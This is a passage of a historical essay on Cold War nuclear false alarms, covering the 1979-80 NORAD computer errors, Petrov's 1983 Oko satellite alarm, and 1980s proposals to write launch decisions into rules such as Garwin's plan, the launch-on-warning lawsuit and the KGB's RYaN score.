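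Borning writes that officers cancelled the alert of 3 June after three minutes and 12 seconds. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, a news report from that week, also gives three minutes for each of the two June alerts. According to Brown's memorandum, the conference ended after 32 minutes.

The shorter figure probably refers to how long it took to recognise the error. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' reading of NORAD's chronology, an "all clear" came three minutes after the first display. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised the false indication within two to three minutes. The other half hour was spent on procedure. Hart and Goldwater accept that the Pentagon's duty officer called the more serious conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces calls this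 reading far too generous, and the timetable supports the criticism. NORAD had assessed the data as false about nine minutes before the conference, and the conference itself caused an aircraft to take off.

Strategic Air Command's conduct on 6 June is even harder to defend. Bomber and tanker crews started their engines again, three days after the same fault had produced the same kind of display. The duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack, so he could not apply his own judgement to the computer's output. NORAD gave its formal "no" after about three and a half minutes and the conference ended after four, but Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

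Starting bomber engines is reversible, and Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent because the bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack. According to Borning, the precautions on 3 June involved about 100 B-52 crews and the land-based missile crews, and submarines were also notified. The Soviet Union could see some of these precautions, but Pentagon officials said that Soviet readiness did not noticeably rise in response. They would not rule out that another false alert could set off a chain of alerts on both sides.

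### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these alarms concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, told it in a 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and the targets. Odom called again to say that 2,200 missiles were coming. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

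The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, dates it to 3 June 1980. In his version, Gates blamed exercise tapes that someone had put into the computer, which favours 1979.

Most of the other evidence favours 1980. The June alarm began at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington, and the Pentagon convened its serious conference at about 2:49. Odom was on that conference call, which he described as "eerie" in a note quoted by the National Security Archive. The 1980 alarm lasted half an hour, which leaves more time for three calls with pauses between them than the 1979 alarm, which officers cleared in six to eight minutes. The figures of 250 and 2,200 are also close to the 220 and 2,020 on the screens of 3 June.

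Most likely, the call took place on 3 June 1980 and Gates, retelling Brzezinski's account many years later, attached the cause of the 1979 alarm to it. The account may also mix in the night of 3 October 1979, when Odom did receive a four o'clock call, about the supposed submarine launch off Oregon. None of this is certain, because Brown's memoranda to Carter about the two alarms do not mention any call to Brzezinski. The June date is also problematic because the command posts already believed by 2:49 that the data were false, and it is odd that Odom would have reported 2,200 missiles without saying so.

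### Which cues a program could have checked

Hart and Goldwater list three observations that convinced officers in June 1980 that the warning was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the displays did not develop as they would in a real launch, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. According to NORAD's chronology, its computers had also generated no alarm level. Only one of Hart and Goldwater's three cues was available in November 1979.

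| Cue | November 1979 | June 1980 | What a program would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensors report no launch | Present | Present | Sensor data by a route that avoids the suspect computer |
| Command posts show different numbers | Absent | Present | A copy of what each post's screen shows |
| The numbers do not develop like an attack | Absent | Present | Flight times and a record of earlier displays |

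Comparing the displays would have been the easiest check to program, and on 3 June it could have raised doubt within seconds. Checking the timing of events is also simple in extreme cases. On 3 June, about eight minutes after the first intercontinental missiles appeared on any screen, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 as having landed, although such missiles need about half an hour to reach their targets. But a well-written simulation passes both checks, because its missiles take off, fly and land at the right times, and one computer sends it to every display.

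The sensor check worked every time, but it too has a condition, which is that the sensors must be working. Brown's account of 1979 makes this explicit by saying that the satellites and radars were "operating normally". As with the unfinished BMEWS sites in 1960, a lack of detections from a sensor that is not working does not show that there is no attack.

These checks can show that a display is wrong, but only the sensor data are evidence of whether an attack is under way. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data on 3 June, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. A program that answered "false alarm" whenever the displays disagreed could miss a real attack that followed false data. It would be safer to discard the faulty display and go on judging the sensor data alone.

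### What the conference counts leave out

Of the 147 conferences on possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted, 78 took place in 1979 and 69 in just the first half of 1980, so they were becoming more frequent. Routine conferences increased faster, from 1,544 to 2,159 over the same periods. None of the routine conferences arose from an error inside the computers or communications equipment. Nobody kept records of such errors until June 1980, but NORAD's spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year.

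The errors described here had no measured base rate, although they caused two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences. The other two began with sensor data. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch off Oregon, and in March 1980, sensors detected a Soviet training launch near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible path of one missile in the March launch covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles' impact points were found to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Comparing displays or consulting the sensors would not have exposed an error in that case, because the missiles were real and the officers had to follow their flight.

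The declassified papers describe six cases of false data from computers or tests between November 1979 and June 1980. Two of the six led to a Threat Assessment Conference, compared with two of the 147 possibly threatening detections. These are small numbers, and milder computer errors probably went unrecorded. Still, the obvious cause of the difference is that a computer error can produce reports of 9,000 objects, while a sensor error usually produces reports of only one or a few.

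The three alarms of May and June 1980 complicate the reasoning behind a missile-count rule. Petrov took a small number of missiles as a sign of error, but NORAD's chronology lists large counts that appeared suddenly, "such as 200, 2000", among the features common to the 1980 alarms. In peacetime, a sudden huge count was therefore a sign of a fault, but it would also be a sign of the massive attack that doctrine predicted, so the count alone cannot distinguish a fault from an attack.

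### The repairs

In *False Alerts*, a US Department of Defense memorandum of August 1980, Brown named three problems that contributed to the June alarms: the failed circuit, programs that detected errors poorly, and NORAD's inability to see what it was sending. He wrote that correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alerts.

On 3 June 1980, the NORAD crew were the people best qualified to explain the false missile numbers, but they could not see them. Data reached NORAD's own screens by a separate route, so those screens showed no false numbers, and the crew assumed that everyone else saw the same thing. NORAD therefore installed monitors on the outgoing lines, with lights and sounds to alert its staff whenever a warning message went out. It also removed the field for the number of missiles from its filler messages.

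The system's error detection needed more thought. It used simple checks, but removed and restored them as messages passed from one machine to the next. If a machine corrupted a message after removing the check, it would then calculate a new check that matched the corrupted message, and the next machine would detect no error. Simple checks can also miss multiple errors in the same message. A parity check, for instance, adds one bit to make the number of ones even, so it can't detect an error that changes two bits.

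Brown's engineers chose a cyclic redundancy code. The sender treats the message as a single binary number, divides it by a fixed number under special arithmetic rules and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. With a 16-bit remainder, only about one in 65,000 randomly corrupted messages would go undetected. Brown accepted a three-month delay in returning the main computer to full operation so that his engineers could install the code. It would not have caught the false attack of November 1979, because the simulated attack messages were intact and the code detects only corrupted ones.

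NORAD's remedy for that kind of error was physical separation. In September 1980 it opened a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain, with no electrical connection to the live system. Meanwhile, it ran its warnings through a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which left staff without some of the displays they used for detailed attack assessment.

The Joint Chiefs also ordered commanders in June 1980 not to move forces or raise their readiness on computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. A program could apply this written rule for judging warnings. The rule would have kept the bomber crews in their barracks on both days in June.

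The engineers never fully explained why the chip failed. The Pacific Command history states that it "simply wore out", but the suspect circuit did not fail again in later tests, and Brown wrote in August that the physical cause was still unknown. The main computer contained 552 circuit boards of generally similar design, and a team of outside experts told Brown that nobody was likely to make so large a system completely failure-proof. The new instructions allowed for such failures by using direct sensor data as a fallback. This protected the forces from any fault in NORAD's computers, but not from a satellite that falsely reported missiles.

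## Serpukhov-15, September 1983: a warning of five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite falsely reported the launch of five American missiles. NORAD's officers had checked warnings against satellite data in 1979 and 1980, but the same check could not have exposed this error, because the satellite data were themselves misleading. The satellite belonged to Oko ("eye"), a network that the Soviet Union had formally accepted for service nine months earlier. Its data went to Serpukhov-15, a command centre about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty.

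### How Oko looked for missiles

A satellite that looks straight down has to find a missile's exhaust against sunlit cloud. The Oko satellites instead looked across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against cold, dark space. According to Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, this works only while the satellite is low in the sky as seen from the missile. If the satellite is too high, its line of sight continues past the missile and ends on cloud or ground. Podvig calculates the limiting angle α as follows:

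cos α = (R + height of the highest clouds) / (R + height at which the missile's motor burns out)

R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres. With clouds up to 10 kilometres and burnout at 200 kilometres, α is just under 14 degrees. Podvig gives a working limit of 12 to 15 degrees.

The satellites stayed within this limit by flying long, narrow orbits that rose to almost 40,000 kilometres. Each could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*), so the network needed at least four satellites and had room for nine. The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15 for processing. They also carried smaller telescopes, which gave the operators a wide view in infrared and visible light.

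Less is known about how the Soviet computers picked out missiles from these images. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the American method in detail but says only that the Soviet Union could in principle have used a similar one. An American satellite measured the brightness of squares about a kilometre across. A filter removed the slowly changing part of the signal, which is mostly natural background. If the remaining, fast-changing part exceeded a preset threshold, a computer compared that square with the same square ten seconds before and after. A real missile would usually move to another square in that time, while most natural sources would hardly move.

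Sunlight reflected from cloud can pass the filter and the threshold if it is bright enough and appears suddenly. Forden and colleagues suggest that this happened above Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana. Cloud normally scatters sunlight in all directions, and the air absorbs much of it at the wavelengths the sensors use, but high cloud has little air above it. Near the autumn equinox, they argue, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high cloud concentrated sunlight into the sensor like a mirror. The designers had chosen the grazing view to keep sunlight out, but in this alignment it made the problem much worse.

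It is harder to explain how the false signal passed the comparison over successive seconds, since cloud does not climb like a missile. But a mirror-like reflection shifts as the Earth turns and the satellite moves, and software might have mistaken this shift for a missile's motion. Oko may also have had a weaker test, or none.

The proposed alignment also conflicts with the reported time of the alarm. Forden and colleagues put the alarm shortly after midnight, Moscow time, and place the sun directly behind Malmstrom as seen from the satellite. Montana was ten hours behind Moscow, so it was about two in the afternoon there, with the sun roughly 40 degrees above the horizon. The sun would not have been low enough for a grazing reflection until about five hours later. Either the time or the geometry must be wrong, or the light came from cloud somewhere else in the satellite's view.

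The general cause is better supported than the exact location. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues themselves call the cloud over Malmstrom a guess.

Oko's designers considered sunlight mainly as something that could blind a satellite. They planned overlapping coverage so that direct sun or reflections would be unlikely to blind every satellite in view of the missile fields at once. This overlap could also have exposed a false launch if a second satellite had been observing from another position and had detected no launch. Podvig's list shows seven satellites working that night, with none in the orbital positions on either side of Cosmos 1382, which raised the alarm. If the list is right, Cosmos 1382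 was probably the only satellite observing the missile fields, though a footnote in the same article differs on which positions had satellites the year before.

### The night in order

Petrov knew the software better than most duty officers would have. He was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at the command centre.

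The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) gives the fullest account in Petrov's own words. A siren sounded and a large red screen showed the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability "highest". Petrov remembered sitting still for a few seconds. A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the computers changed the alert from "launch" to "missile strike". Podvig writes that a few minutes, rather than one, passed between the first reported launch and the others.

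The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Specialists who were watching for the missiles separately told Petrov they had seen none. The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", but Podvig describes a visual check of the satellite's pictures, which fits Oko's design better. The instructions gave these specialists only a supporting role, and the duty officer was supposed to base his decision on the computer's output. Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he had been right when no missile had landed 23 minutes later.

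Petrov decided what assessment would follow the warning, but probably not whether the high command would see it. According to Podvig, the computer automatically sent the alarm to the command post of the early-warning army, and it appears to have gone on from there to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues thought this possible as early as 2000, because Petrov's account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for more information. In the best-known version of the story, Petrov kept the warning from his superiors. The BBC article supports that version in its opening paragraphs but contradicts it further down, where he makes the telephone call.

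### Did the software count the missiles?

The change from "launch" to "missile strike" suggests that Oko's software already contained a rule about the number of missiles. The rule ranked five launches as more serious than one, whereas Petrov thought five were too few to be credible. In treating more missiles as a more serious warning, Oko resembled the American alarm levels of the early 1960s.

Podvig says the Soviet warning system could report threat levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". These examples come from his 2012 article on a satellite command centre, so they may not match the software of 1983. He also thinks some alarms, such as one for a massive launch, may have gone to the General Staff automatically, with assessments from lower command posts following later.

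The number of launches needed to change the system's warning from "launch" to "missile strike" is unknown. It is also unclear whether Krokus, the terminals that displayed warnings at higher command posts, showed different signals for one missile, five and hundreds. The answer to this second question affects how dangerous we should judge the night to have been. If the General Staff's screens showed only that an attack was under way, Petrov's assessment was the main reason for doubt. If they showed a small group of targets, the officers there could have reasoned about the number themselves.

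### What Petrov said, and when

Every account of Petrov's reasoning dates from long after the event. He kept silent for ten years, and the story reached the press only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The logbook might have shown the order of events, but his superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in it.

The Washington Post told Petrov's story in 1999. As Sweeney (2022) relays it in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, the satellites reported one missile, then another, until there were five. By March 2000 the small number of missiles had become the main explanation for Petrov's judgment. Forden and colleagues wrote that he expected the United States to start a war only with a massive attack, and so concluded that nobody would start one with five missiles.

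Podvig's summary draws on *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 book by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov in 2006. It gives three reasons why Petrov doubted the alert: a surprise American attack was unlikely even in a tense year, an attack would not consist of a few missiles, and the system was new and known to give false alarms. Speaking to the BBC in 2013, Petrov emphasized other reasons: the specialists saw no missiles, and the alert was suspiciously strong. The BBC's account does not mention the low number of missiles as a reason.

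These accounts are compatible, since a person can have several reasons and mention different ones to different interviewers. But because the accounts vary, we can't safely treat the missile count as the reason for his decision. The other reasons also differed considerably in how well they supported that decision that night.

He had good reason to distrust the system. Of the first 13 Oko satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, and Podvig mentions continuing software problems. Until early 1981 the satellites flew in a test arrangement that kept them from seeing the operational American missile fields. September 1983 was the first autumn equinox since Oko had formally entered service, so the operators had little experience of the light at that time of year. The crew at Thule had been similarly inexperienced when the moon rose in 1960.

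The visual check was useful because it did not depend on the program that had raised the alarm. But it used the same satellite, looking towards the same glare, and it is unclear whether the operators would have seen a real missile in those conditions.

The lack of confirmation from radar was much weaker evidence of a false alarm. *Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today, 2016) notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But Soviet radars were on Soviet territory and could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that they would give at most 15 minutes' warning, and Podvig estimates about 10. A missile from Montana takes about half an hour to arrive, so the radars would also have shown nothing for the first 15 or 20 minutes of a real attack.

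Petrov's most unusual reason for doubt was the strength of the alert. He told the BBC that a detected target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that this was possible in the circumstances. He may have meant that a real missile, seen in poor conditions, should have failed or only just passed some of the checks. A program could use this idea if its designers had recorded how real launches usually scored on each check. It would then treat an unusually perfect result as a reason for doubt, whereas Oko gave such a result its highest reliability rating.

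Besides weighing the evidence about the missiles, Petrov did not want to be responsible for a war. He told the BBC that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake" if he made one. This concern seems to have influenced him strongly, because in 2013 he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. An officer who reports a malfunction at those odds must think that a false confirmation would be worse than a mistaken dismissal. To reproduce his decision, a programmer would have to specify how bad each error would be, and accept a high risk of missing an attack.

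### One missile or five?

In some retellings, Petrov dismissed the first launch as a computer error before the other four appeared, then dismissed those too. If so, his original reason cannot have been that five missiles were too few for a real attack. He could still have reasoned that one was too few, and with more justification, since a single missile is even less like a massive strike. But each later report would have counted against his conclusion by making the warning look a little more like an attack. He would have rejected those reports mainly because he already distrusted the satellite.

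The more detailed accounts suggest that Petrov decided only after further warnings. In the BBC's version, the second siren came only a minute after the first, while Petrov was still hesitating, and he made his call after the fifth missile was reported. Podvig also places the checks and the report after the alert had risen to an attack. Petrov most likely began to doubt at the first siren and decided once the system had reported five missiles.

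In that case the count could have influenced him, but it would be hard to work out how much, because by then he also had the results of the equipment checks and the visual check. If his 2013 estimate reflects what he thought at the time, all of his reasons together got him no further than even odds. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that five missiles were plainly too few to be an attack.

### What size of attack the Soviet Union expected

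Petrov's belief about American plans matched the purpose of the Soviet warning system. Podvig found that the system's main requirement was to detect an attack large enough to endanger Soviet retaliation. It did not have to detect isolated launches or cover every place a missile might come from, and it never could. He bases this partly on design decisions, such as leaving submarine missiles outside Oko's task because those missiles alone did not seriously threaten Soviet strategic forces.

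Oko's designers had not required it to be reliable about small numbers of missiles, which is a reason to doubt a report of five, whatever one believes about American strategy. However, Oko counted only missiles launched from American land bases. If the United States had fired five of those and a hundred from submarines, Oko's count would still have been five. A missile-count rule would have compared that partial count with the number expected in a whole attack.

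Popular accounts usually say that Petrov expected hundreds of missiles. The figure is plausible, but Podvig's studies describe the Soviet expectation only as a massive or large-scale attack, without the specific number a programmer would need.

A warning of only five missiles also gave the Soviet Union a reason to wait that did not depend on guessing what the enemy would do. Soviet planners expected to lose most of their land-based missiles in a first strike and to retaliate with what was left. In one document that Podvig cites, the assumption was that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Five missiles could do only limited damage to such a force, so the Soviet Union could still retaliate if it waited and the warning proved true. The exception would be a small strike aimed at the leadership, a danger the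 Soviet Union took seriously enough to build backup command posts and a system of missiles that could carry launch orders to the silos.

### Would the high command have believed it?

The BBC article states that Soviet procedure was to answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear strike, and that in the political climate of 1983 retaliation would have been almost certain. Blair, whose timetable for an American decision appears above, also thought that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. The warning came at a tense time, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner and while the United States was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

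Podvig disagrees, mainly because of the steps between a warning and a launch. The warning would go from Serpukhov-15 to the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and then the General Staff. If the General Staff accepted it, a duty officer would set up a conference call with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could agree to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command would connect the channels they needed to do so. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders gave any order to fire.

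On this account, if Petrov had reported the attack as real, the worst likely result would have been a preliminary command. Podvig concludes that the danger of the incident is "somewhat exaggerated" and that someone higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, a study of Russia's newer warning satellites, agrees that senior officers could well have dismissed the alarm when the radars failed to confirm it.

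Earlier Soviet false alarms support this view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command post, including the General Staff's. The army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer processed the path of an American missile, which the site used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither event set off the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s a technical fault automatically ordered about thirty missile force command posts to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

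These cases are limited as evidence because they all happened before Oko entered service and before the Soviet Union began, in the early 1980s, to prepare its forces to launch while an attack was still in progress. According to Podvig, that newer plan still relied on detecting nuclear explosions but gave early warning a larger role. In 1994, he had written that the Soviet Union acquired the capability to launch on warning in 1982, when it connected the satellites to its nuclear command system. This does not contradict his later view, since having the capability does not mean planning to use it, but it does show that the option existed in September 1983.

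Podvig also acknowledges that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, and that historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He found no evidence that the General Staff was considering acting on the warning, but this doesn't show what it would have done if the officer responsible for the satellites had confirmed the attack.

Even so, Podvig has the better argument about an immediate launch. The BBC's claim leaves out the steps between a warning and an order, and Blair's estimate assumes that the leaders thought they had to decide within minutes. Podvig's reconstruction suggests that they did not. A preliminary command would still have been dangerous, because it would have removed a physical barrier to launching and authorised a reserve command post to order a strike if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. There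 would then have been fewer safeguards to prevent a second error, or an American reaction to Soviet preparations, from leading to a launch.

### Changes after the alarm

Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to blame him to avoid admitting that the Soviet Union had rushed a flawed system into service. Forden and colleagues report that later changes to the hardware and software filtered out these rare reflections, but they do not explain how the new filter worked. Because Oko sent its images to the ground for processing, engineers could store a detailed record of how the Earth looked in different seasons and lighting, and use it to improve the software. The American satellites discarded most of this information in orbit.

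The Soviet Union also added a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic in 1984. According to Forden and colleagues, it gave a second view of the missile fields from a very different angle, so a reflection that caused a false detection on one satellite would not cause one on the other. Podvig, one of those colleagues, writes that the new satellite viewed American launches at exactly the same angles as the older ones, and that sunlight could still blind it. Both statements can be true if Podvig means the satellite's height above the horizon and Forden and colleagues mean its compass direction. In that case, the new satellite had the same weakness as the older ones, but at different times of day.

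A second generation of satellites, which the Soviet Union began to launch in 1991, could look for missiles against the background of the Earth. According to Hendrickx, the later Tundra satellites should have enough computing power to do much of the processing on board, so that operators can advise the leadership sooner. The operators may also have fewer ways to challenge the result. If Ryabikhin is right that the designers removed the visual channel, a later officer in Petrov's position would lack the only check Petrov had that night that did not rely on the algorithm.

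## Attempts in the 1980s to write the decision into rules

Oko's software estimated whether an attack was under way, and people decided how to respond. By then American and Soviet specialists were also working on rules for the response itself, or for estimating how likely an attack was before any warning came. The table compares four cases. The launch-on-warning row gives the allegations of a man who sued the US government, not an official description.

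| Case | Inputs | Rule | Output | Human role left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin's proposal | Launches detected by several infrared satellites | If the attack is massive, carry out a plan fixed in advance | About 50 missiles fired | Leaders confirm that a massive attack is under way |
| Launch on warning, as Johnson described it | Electronic warning of approaching missiles | Fire before anyone has confirmed actual hostilities | A retaliatory strike | Too little time for a presidential decision |
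| RYaN computer model | Reportedly about 40,000 weighted indicators of strength | Compare the Soviet total with an American total fixed at 100 | A regular score for the leadership | Leaders decide what a low score means |
| Perimeter | Advance permission, loss of contact with the leadership, signs of nuclear explosions | Permit retaliation only if all three are present | Missiles that transmit launch orders | By most accounts, a bunker crew decides |

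### Garwin's fifty missiles

Around 1980 the American physicist and defence consultant Richard Garwin proposed a system for launching some of the country's land-based Minuteman missiles while a Soviet attack was still on its way. According to Borning's summary, the United States would switch the system on only if its submarines had become vulnerable. Until then the submarines could retaliate later, so there was no need to launch the Minuteman missiles before the attack arrived.

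Garwin fixed the response in advance but left attack assessment to a person. With the system on, the President would only have to confirm, using data from several infrared satellites, that a massive attack was under way. About 50 missiles would then leave their silos.

He accepted that false sensor data might cause a launch, and he defended the plan partly by arguing that it would limit the harm from such a mistake. The United States had about 1,000 Minutemen, so firing 50 by mistake would leave nearly all of them in their silos. The 50 could also take off unarmed, and their warheads would arm only if they received a coded command in flight.

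Launching missiles unarmed would give leaders much more time. In Blair's timetable, crews fire at minute 20 at the earliest, and the first attacking warheads explode at about minute 27. At that point, an American missile with a half-hour flight would still have more than 20 minutes to travel. Leaders could wait for explosions on American soil before arming its warheads, provided the warheads could still receive a command.

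Garwin also considered missiles that took off armed and could receive a command to disarm. If communications failed, these missiles would explode even after a false alarm, whereas missiles that needed a command to arm would do nothing even after a real attack. In a third version, missiles would be irrevocably armed at launch, so a mistake could not be corrected.

He judged the risk of an accidental launch to be tiny. The missiles would respond only to a secret code of about 20 digits. He estimated that if they received 1,000 random signals a minute, chance firings would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. His arithmetic is of the right order. A 20-digit code has 10²⁰ possible values, and 1,000 signals a minute make about 526 million a year, so a random signal would match the code about once in 190 billion years.

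An accidental war is much more likely to start because people believe a false warning and send the correct code than because lightning or radio noise imitates the code. Borning calls the calculation correct in a narrow sense but "most misleading", since it leaves out everything else that might go wrong. He is also wary of other tiny probabilities that assume safeguards fail independently. In 1975 a single fire in a cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many redundant safety systems.

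Borning's second objection is the most serious, because the unarmed missiles, which Garwin proposed in order to make a mistake harmless, could turn it into a war. Soviet radars would detect 50 missiles coming but would not show that the warheads were inactive, so the Soviet Union might fire back before the Americans had decided anything. Garwin later described a similar reaction in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987). He expected that after a Soviet first strike, the Soviet Union would be ready to fire its remaining missiles as soon as the United States launched. He was discussing a real war, but Soviet officers who detected 50 missiles after an American false alarm would have had even more reason to think they were the victims of a first strike.

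The third objection is that Garwin's plan gave up two-sensor confirmation, because it did not wait for radar to confirm a warning from the infrared satellites. Several satellites can make up for one that breaks down, but a fault in shared software could affect them all.

The plan would have handled the alarms of those years fairly well. In November 1979 and June 1980 the satellites detected no launches, so direct satellite data would have prevented a retaliatory launch. The Serpukhov-15 alarm came from a satellite, but five missiles would hardly have counted as a massive attack.

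Garwin's plan depends on a missile count, although Borning's summary gives no number for "massive". Unlike Petrov's count, this one is used to show whether there is any need to fire quickly, since five missiles cannot destroy a thousand silos whether the report is true or false.

In the autumn of 1979 Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, objected to the new launch-under-attack option in the nuclear war plan. The National Security Archive reports that he opposed firing Minuteman missiles quickly on electronic warnings because he did not think the warning systems were good enough. President Reagan nevertheless included launch on warning in his criteria for nuclear planning, to keep Moscow "uncertain".

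General Ellis of Strategic Air Command gave Congress a similar reason, calling the option useful because an enemy could not know whether, or under what conditions, the United States would use it. A published rule would weaken that kind of deterrence, since an enemy who knew the threshold could plan an attack just below it. But keeping the rule secret prevents outsiders from checking it for errors.

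### The lawsuit against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked a federal court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. The central issue in his case was who makes the decision when a rule already connects a warning to a launch.

*Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), the record of a July 1985 appeal hearing in the Ninth Circuit, gives Johnson's definition, which covered any procedures for launching nuclear missiles in response to an "electronically generated warning" before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. It applied only in peacetime and only to missiles meant to destroy targets in another country. Johnson did not object to missiles that intercept other missiles.

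His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, made two constitutional arguments. The first was that only Congress can declare war, and a launch on warning would begin a nuclear war before Congress could act. The second was that the Constitution gives the President the power to wage war, and launch on warning would delegate that power to a computer and remove his discretion. She said Congress could resolve the first objection by approving the policy, but not the second, because its approval would not restore the President's discretion.

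One judge restated the theory to cover any automatic rule. If a computer will decide whether to strike, the decision to install it is already a decision to fight a nuclear war should certain events occur. On this view, a person still makes the decision, but months or years earlier and without knowing the circumstances.

The government's lawyer, John Penrose, argued that launch on warning was a "political question", a matter the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress, and that judges had no workable standard for deciding it. He did not defend the policy as wise. He also warned that a submarine missile could hit Washington in three minutes, and that a year later the time might be 90 seconds. A judge suggested in a question that the ability to respond to such an attack would itself be a powerful deterrent.

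Penrose's example supported Johnson's argument as much as his own. If a missile could arrive in three minutes, the United States might well want a prepared response, but no President could make a considered decision in that time. Penrose's figures were probably too low, since Sankaran's shortest flight time is eight minutes. For a land-based missile, Blair's timetable gives the President about seven minutes to deliberate. So the claim that the President would have no time is too strong for land-based missiles, but much more plausible for missiles launched from submarines close to the coast.

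The courts never reached that issue on any ground now known:

- In 1984 a district court dismissed the suit because it raised political issues that judges were not competent to decide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985).
- In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning.
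- Johnson then sued again. As Borning described the new case in 1987, it alleged that the Secretary of Defense was already operating such a capability, and that the short times unlawfully passed the President's powers to his subordinates.
- Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* lists a further appeal decision in Johnson's name on 27 June 1988, with an opinion by Judge Beezer.

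Johnson probably lost in 1988 because he lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show an injury of his own. According to the legal citation site Syfert, a federal court cited the decision in 2015 next to a case about nuclear testing, in which the plaintiffs lacked standing because they shared the alleged injury with "all mankind". If Johnson lost for the same reason, the danger of accidental nuclear war was too widespread for one citizen to sue over.

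The first suit alleged delegation to a computer, while the second alleged delegation to subordinates, which fits the American system better. Officers judged the warnings, and in June 1980 a standing instruction, not a computer, required the duty officer to alert the bombers. Blair, a former launch officer, testified that the country was "operationally geared for launch on warning". He said the warning system tolerated faults fairly well, but not well enough to justify relying on it so heavily.

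According to Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered launch on warning technically feasible in 1969 but opposed it. He feared the results of a false alarm and of a small or accidental Soviet attack. The warning of such an attack would be true, but a full automatic response would still be a disaster.

### The RYaN score

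The Soviet Union also tried to estimate the danger of an attack before any missile took off. In 1981 it began an intelligence operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad looked for signs of Western war preparations, such as unusual activity at ministries. The KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model that compared the strength of the Soviet Union and the United States.

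The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gave the best-known description of the model in its 1990 review of the 1983 war scare, which the US government released in 2015. The model reportedly used about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic elements. Its designers chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model set American strength at 100 and rated Soviet strength on the same scale.

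Soviet officials reportedly regarded a score of 60 to 70 as reasonably safe and a score below 40 as a sign of dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The scoring was based on the idea that a much stronger United States might be tempted to strike first.

Such a score measures Soviet weakness rather than the danger of an attack. In an invented example, a bad harvest and lower oil income reduce the score from 45 to 39, which takes it across the danger line although nothing in Washington has changed. The model's designers also had no American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union against which to test their weights. Their one example of a surprise attack on the country, from the Second World War, involved a different enemy and different weapons.

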